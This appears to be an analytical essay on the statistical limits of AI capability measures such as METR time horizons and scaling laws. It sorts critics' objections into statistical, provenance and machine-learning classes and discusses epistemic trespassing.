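All these comparisons assume that the numbers show how far apart models are, as well as how they rank. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measures of AI ability can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. A ten-point rise on a benchmark has no fixed meaning, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. Similarly, a pupil who gets six questions right is not 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

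Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates models. With α = 1, going from 27% to 50% is a gain of one unit and going from 50% to 88% is a gain of two. The logistic curve fixes those sizes. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores as well and give different ones.

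Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. The greater worry is that designers build benchmarks to separate the AI models available at the time. If AI models improved more slowly but each new benchmark spread small differences over a wider range of scores, the statistical model could detect this only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the AI models.

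Lewis points out that a model's measured time horizon is roughly an exponential function of its total score on METR's tasks. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. The test results are equally consistent with ability being proportional to hours, which would make this step larger than all earlier progress combined, or to the logarithm of hours, which would make it little more than one doubling among many.

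The reply is that human time is a usable unit even if ability has no natural unit. Lee notes that GPT-2 could do tasks that take a programmer two seconds, while GPT-5 could do tasks that take three hours, or 5,400 times as long. No ordinary benchmark could compare models so far apart. Hours also have a true zero, and they have a practical meaning because employers pay for them. A forecast of 24 hours on a stated set of tasks can turn out right or wrong.

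This only partly answers Lewis. "Twice the horizon" has a definite meaning, but the improvement it requires may vary along the scale, as the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes shows. Doubling the horizon may also require little improvement for very long tasks. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, whereas a team can split a month-long project into parts, much as a school test with a hundred questions is really a hundred short tasks. If most long projects are like that, a model that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might need little extra ability for 160-hour ones. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

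Lewis's objection is stronger against METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. That estimate compares points gained at different levels of a capability index, and the index has no unit like the hour by which to establish that those points are the same size.

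## Which objections need machine-learning knowledge

A statistician can see from its formula that a capability index has no natural unit. The formula does not reveal why Anthropic's models improved or whether they will keep improving. The objections to trend lines differ in the same way, and they fall into three classes according to what a critic has to know:

- Statistical objections follow from the data and the published method alone.
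- Provenance objections also depend on how researchers produced the data, such as whom they timed or what they counted.
- Machine-learning objections depend on how developers train AI systems or why those systems fail.

The table sorts the main objections by what their premises require, whoever raised them.

| Objection | Raised by | Class | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line through a histogram gives a wrong power-law exponent | Clauset and colleagues | Statistical | Held up; both sides of the scale-free network dispute have dropped the method |
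| The published Chinchilla curve misses its data, and its intervals are far too narrow | Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical | Held up |
| A few tasks determine the leading models' horizons | Goel | Statistical | Held up; METR agreed and added tasks |
| METR's success curve makes the trend exponential | Goel | Statistical | Failed; other curves gave a similar trend |
| Difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time | Nguyen and Fithian | Statistical | Cross-validation supports it |
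| Different growth curves fit the same horizons | Moss | Statistical | Held up when Moss added earlier models |
| Albatrosses spent their longest "flights" on land | Edwards and colleagues | Provenance | Held up |
| Kaplan's way of counting parameters distorted the exponent | Pearce and Song | Provenance | Held up, but explains only part of the gap |
| METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long | Moss | Provenance | Not established |
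| METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group | Witkin | Provenance | Partly held up; the level is more doubtful than the slope |
| METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people | ErnestScribbler | Provenance | Untested |
| Forecast horizons far exceed those for work inside AI companies | Naam | Provenance | There is a gap, but the tasks differ |
| Kaplan's warmup and optimiser settings held back small models | Porian and colleagues | Machine learning | Held up in new training runs |
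| Developers can train towards METR's published task topics | Goel | Machine learning | Possible, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing power | *METR Time Horizons* | Machine learning | Had not happened by November 2026 |

Readers can misinterpret a correct calculation if they don't know where the data came from. When METR enlarged its task suite, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell. A reader who saw only the two estimates would conclude that progress had sped up. METR has published the data for both suites, so an outsider who knows the suite changed can separate the effect of the new tasks from any change in the pace of progress.

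Nguyen and Fithian limit the scope of their own work in a similar way. They say a time horizon is a valid measure of ability only if the tasks represent real work, a single number adequately describes a task's difficulty or a model's ability, and human time has the same meaning for every task. They assume these conditions hold and that METR measured the times well enough. They test only whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, and whether equal increases in the horizon mean the same thing along the whole scale.

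A statistician can answer those two questions from METR's results, but explaining an unfavorable answer is harder. Nguyen and Fithian note that the time humans took was only weakly related to AI success on a set of video-understanding tasks that METR studied in 2025. Mertens and colleagues also found a weak relation in 2026, across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A statistician can measure such a correlation without knowing about AI, but can't explain why a video task that is quick for humans is hard for a model.

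### Cases on the border

Besiroglu and colleagues needed no knowledge of language models to show that the published Chinchilla curve was wrong. By their test, the probability of so large a gap in fit was about 1 in 10^16 if the constants were right, even when they used the unrounded values. The test could not show what had caused the misfit, because that depended on how the original team had produced the curve. Only after publishing a first version did they learn that the team had rounded the constants too far and stopped the optimiser too soon. An analyst in any field could make either mistake.

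The published numbers showed that Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents disagreed, but explaining why took knowledge of how models are trained. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of Kaplan's own charts, the best run at many computing budgets had no more than about 3,000 steps, the length of the warmup. Someone who trains models would suspect from this that the warmup was too long, whereas a statistician would see ordinary points near a line. It took new training runs to show how much the warmup had changed the exponent.

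Pearce and Song got a long way on the same problem with algebra. They needed to know that a language model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and that Kaplan had left these out of the parameter count. The length of each list is the model's width, d, so the vocabulary parameters grow in proportion to d. If larger models keep the same shape, their number of layers also grows with d, and the other parameters grow as d³. The total is then

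N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3),

where N is the number of parameters that Kaplan counted. Using the list of models in the Chinchilla paper, Pearce and Song estimated ω at about 47,500. With that value, the vocabulary accounts for half of all parameters when N is about 10 million, and for most of them in smaller models.

They put this total into the Chinchilla formula and solved for the best N at each computing budget. The resulting curve approaches a power law at each end of the scale, with an exponent of β/(β + α/3) for very small models and β/(β + α) for very large ones. With the refitted constants, these exponents are 0.76 and 0.51. Kaplan's smallest models had fewer than 1,000 parameters, so a single line fitted through the whole range would be too steep.

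The table lists this as a provenance objection because Kaplan's paper stated the counting rule. The objection still comes close to needing machine-learning knowledge, because a reader who did not know how language models store a vocabulary would have had little reason to suspect the rule.

The dispute over 80% horizons depended partly on one field in METR's public data file. The field, "human_source", contains "baseline" if at least one person completed the task and "estimate" if METR only estimated the time. Alexander Barry, the statistician who works with METR, pointed this out in the comments on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and added that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. Moss had used the file mostly as it was, without looking into how METR obtained the times, and agreed that the estimates could explain why the two analyses differed. An analyst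 needs no knowledge of AI to understand this data field, but does need to know that it matters.

Objections that require only statistics can also be wrong. Moss made a purely statistical mistake by describing METR's figure as the horizon for a task of average difficulty. METR had published its method, but Moss admitted not having really checked this part of it.

### What a fitted curve can show about the future

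Statistics can show that several curves fit equally well, as with Moss's four growth curves for METR's horizons. Moss also tried a fifth, in which ability becomes infinite on some future date. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of plausible dates and narrows it if the data favour some of them. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about the date.

A statistician can, however, calculate when new data should be enough to distinguish two curves. Suppose horizons double every 4.3 months on one curve. On the other, the first doubling also takes 4.3 months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the last. After a year, the curves are 0.3 of a doubling apart, which is hard to detect if individual models scatter by half a doubling. After two years, they are 2.2 doublings apart, a factor of about 4.5, and a few models would be enough to tell them apart.

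Anyone who needs a long-range forecast before then has to choose a curve on other grounds, usually a view about what causes the growth. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, which according to Newsroom America has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. If it is the main cause, time horizons on checkable tasks could keep growing quickly while performance on work that needs judgement improves much less. The slowdown forecast in *METR Time Horizons* also relies on a view about reinforcement learning.

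A forecaster who thinks practice data matter most would expect slower growth in fields where such data are scarce or expensive. One who thinks AI is speeding up AI research would choose an accelerating curve. Both can accept the same fit to the same horizons. To settle their disagreement, they would need different evidence, such as how developers use their computing power or how much AI speeds up research.

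A forecaster can reply that a long record of steady growth is evidence whatever its cause. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, even though developers changed their methods during that time. If one source of improvement runs out, another may replace it. One rough way to judge how much weight the record might deserve is to assume that today is equally likely to be any point in the trend's lifetime. A trend that has lasted seven years then has a 50% chance of lasting at least another seven, and a 78% chance of lasting at least another two.

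Events in 2025 fit the historical trend better than they fit one causal argument. Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought an eight-hour time horizon was possible by August if developers used much more reinforcement learning and their large training runs succeeded. Developers achieved both, but there were no very large jumps.

The long-run rate predicted 2026 less well. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used harder tasks and measured a horizon already longer than the one Cotra had calculated from that rate for the end of the year. The record since 2019 is therefore better evidence that growth will continue for another year or two than of how fast it will be. The rule of thumb also overestimates how long a trend will last if people single out charts whose past looks unusually regular. It concerns only a trend's duration, so it doesn't help in choosing between a steady curve and an accelerating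 one.

### Who the critics were

Nguyen and Fithian are statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley. Besiroglu and colleagues worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Cotra, at METR, and Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, are AI forecasters. Porian and colleagues are machine-learning researchers at universities and research centres in Israel, the United States and Germany. Pearce was at Microsoft Research and Song at MIT. Witkin and Naam are writers from outside AI research. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, so readers don't know the author's training.

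A critic's background predicted the kind of objection they raised. The Berkeley statisticians compared success curves, Porian's team trained models, and Witkin asked which people METR had timed.

Expertise in machine learning was a poor guide to whether an objection held up. In *How to game the METR plot*, Goel was right about the small number of tasks but wrong about the logistic curve. Moss's claim about growth curves held up after a refit, but the claim of a tenfold error in the same post did not hold up in the comments. Differences in training can't explain why the same person was right on one point and wrong on another. Hoffmann and colleagues, the Chinchilla team, were experts in machine learning, but they wrongly attributed Kaplan's high exponent to learning-rate decay and misdiagnosed why their own formula conflicted with their other two methods.

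These are only 15 objections, and some were easier to get wrong than others. Nguyen and Fithian set aside the questions about tasks and human completion times that Witkin took on, so they had fewer chances to make mistakes. A fair comparison of backgrounds would need critics from different fields to address the same question.

Access to the right data seems to have mattered more than the critic's field. Edwards and colleagues could correct the albatross flight data because they had satellite records. ErnestScribbler, who reanalysed METR's human times, would have needed more of METR's records to test whether stronger people had done the harder tasks. AI wrote practically all the code for that reanalysis, so programming skill is less of an obstacle than it used to be, but AI cannot reconstruct who attempted which task if the data omit it.

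Machine-learning objections are often the hardest for outsiders to check. Goel noted that a developer could generate practice data for METR's published task topics or buy it from specialist firms. Many of the one-to-four-hour tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was targeting such skills. To measure how such practice affects a time horizon, a critic would need either to know what was in the training data, which developers rarely publish, or to train comparable models with and without the practice.

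### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. One example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested such doses and did not find the claimed benefits.

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, require evidence or skills from several fields. How long METR's trend will continue is a clear example. Experts who realize that they lack some of the evidence or skills for such a question should usually become less confident, learn the other field, or keep to a narrower question. They can still reasonably investigate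 the question, as long as they don't hold confident opinions about it.

The charge doesn't apply to statistical objections, because the critic has the necessary evidence and skill. Two of Ballantyne's exceptions also fit these objections well. The first is that a person may be able to spot a contradiction without expertise in the subject. Besiroglu and colleagues spotted one when they compared the published Chinchilla intervals with the number of training runs. The second exception covers conditional claims. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months holds if growth is exponential, and a statistician can calculate it without knowing whether growth will stay exponential.

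Critics can make a purely statistical objection without machine-learning knowledge, for example by showing that a straight line and an accelerating curve fit the data equally well. But if they go on to predict that growth will accelerate, they need to support that conclusion with knowledge of AI development.

Outsiders who raise provenance objections often have the skill to do so and lack only some of the evidence. Ballantyne suggests that trespassers can gain a kind of right of way by working with someone from the other field. Several critics did something like this. The first author of the original albatross study joined the team that corrected it. Nguyen and Fithian thank Barry for discussions, along with Jonathan Gabor, who contributed to METR's November update. Moss got similar help from METR's staff, but only after publishing a post whose title claimed a tenfold error.

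An outside statistician may lack both the evidence and the skill that machine-learning objections require. The usual defence is that general skills carry over from one field to another. Ballantyne doubts that they often do, but describes an experiment in which they did. Some schoolboys in Cincinnati learned how water bends light before shooting at an underwater target. When the researchers changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than boys who hadn't had the lesson. Skills can also carry over to problems they don't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number, apparently because they treated the question as an ordinary arithmetic problem.

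Critics who know the literature on power-law distributions can correctly apply its warnings about high R² values and narrow ranges to AI scaling laws. They would be mistaken to ask for a tail cutoff in a chart of loss against computing power, because only a distribution needs one.

Levy and Varley are more sympathetic to outsiders in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognize, but must also know how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking other people's opinions, and the shape of the existing debate, very seriously. Goel and Moss did this when they revised their claims after METR researchers and others replied. Simply accepting the insiders' view would have been a mistake in the Chinchilla case, because the original team's explanations were wrong.

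Ballantyne's argument mainly concerns experts who know they are outside their field. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) argues that a good account must also explain what is wrong when experts don't know this. The point applies to researchers who draw trend lines as well as to their critics. Estimating a scaling law takes both statistical skill and knowledge of machine learning, and a statistician with no experience of language models could have questioned the Chinchilla team's confidence intervals before publication.
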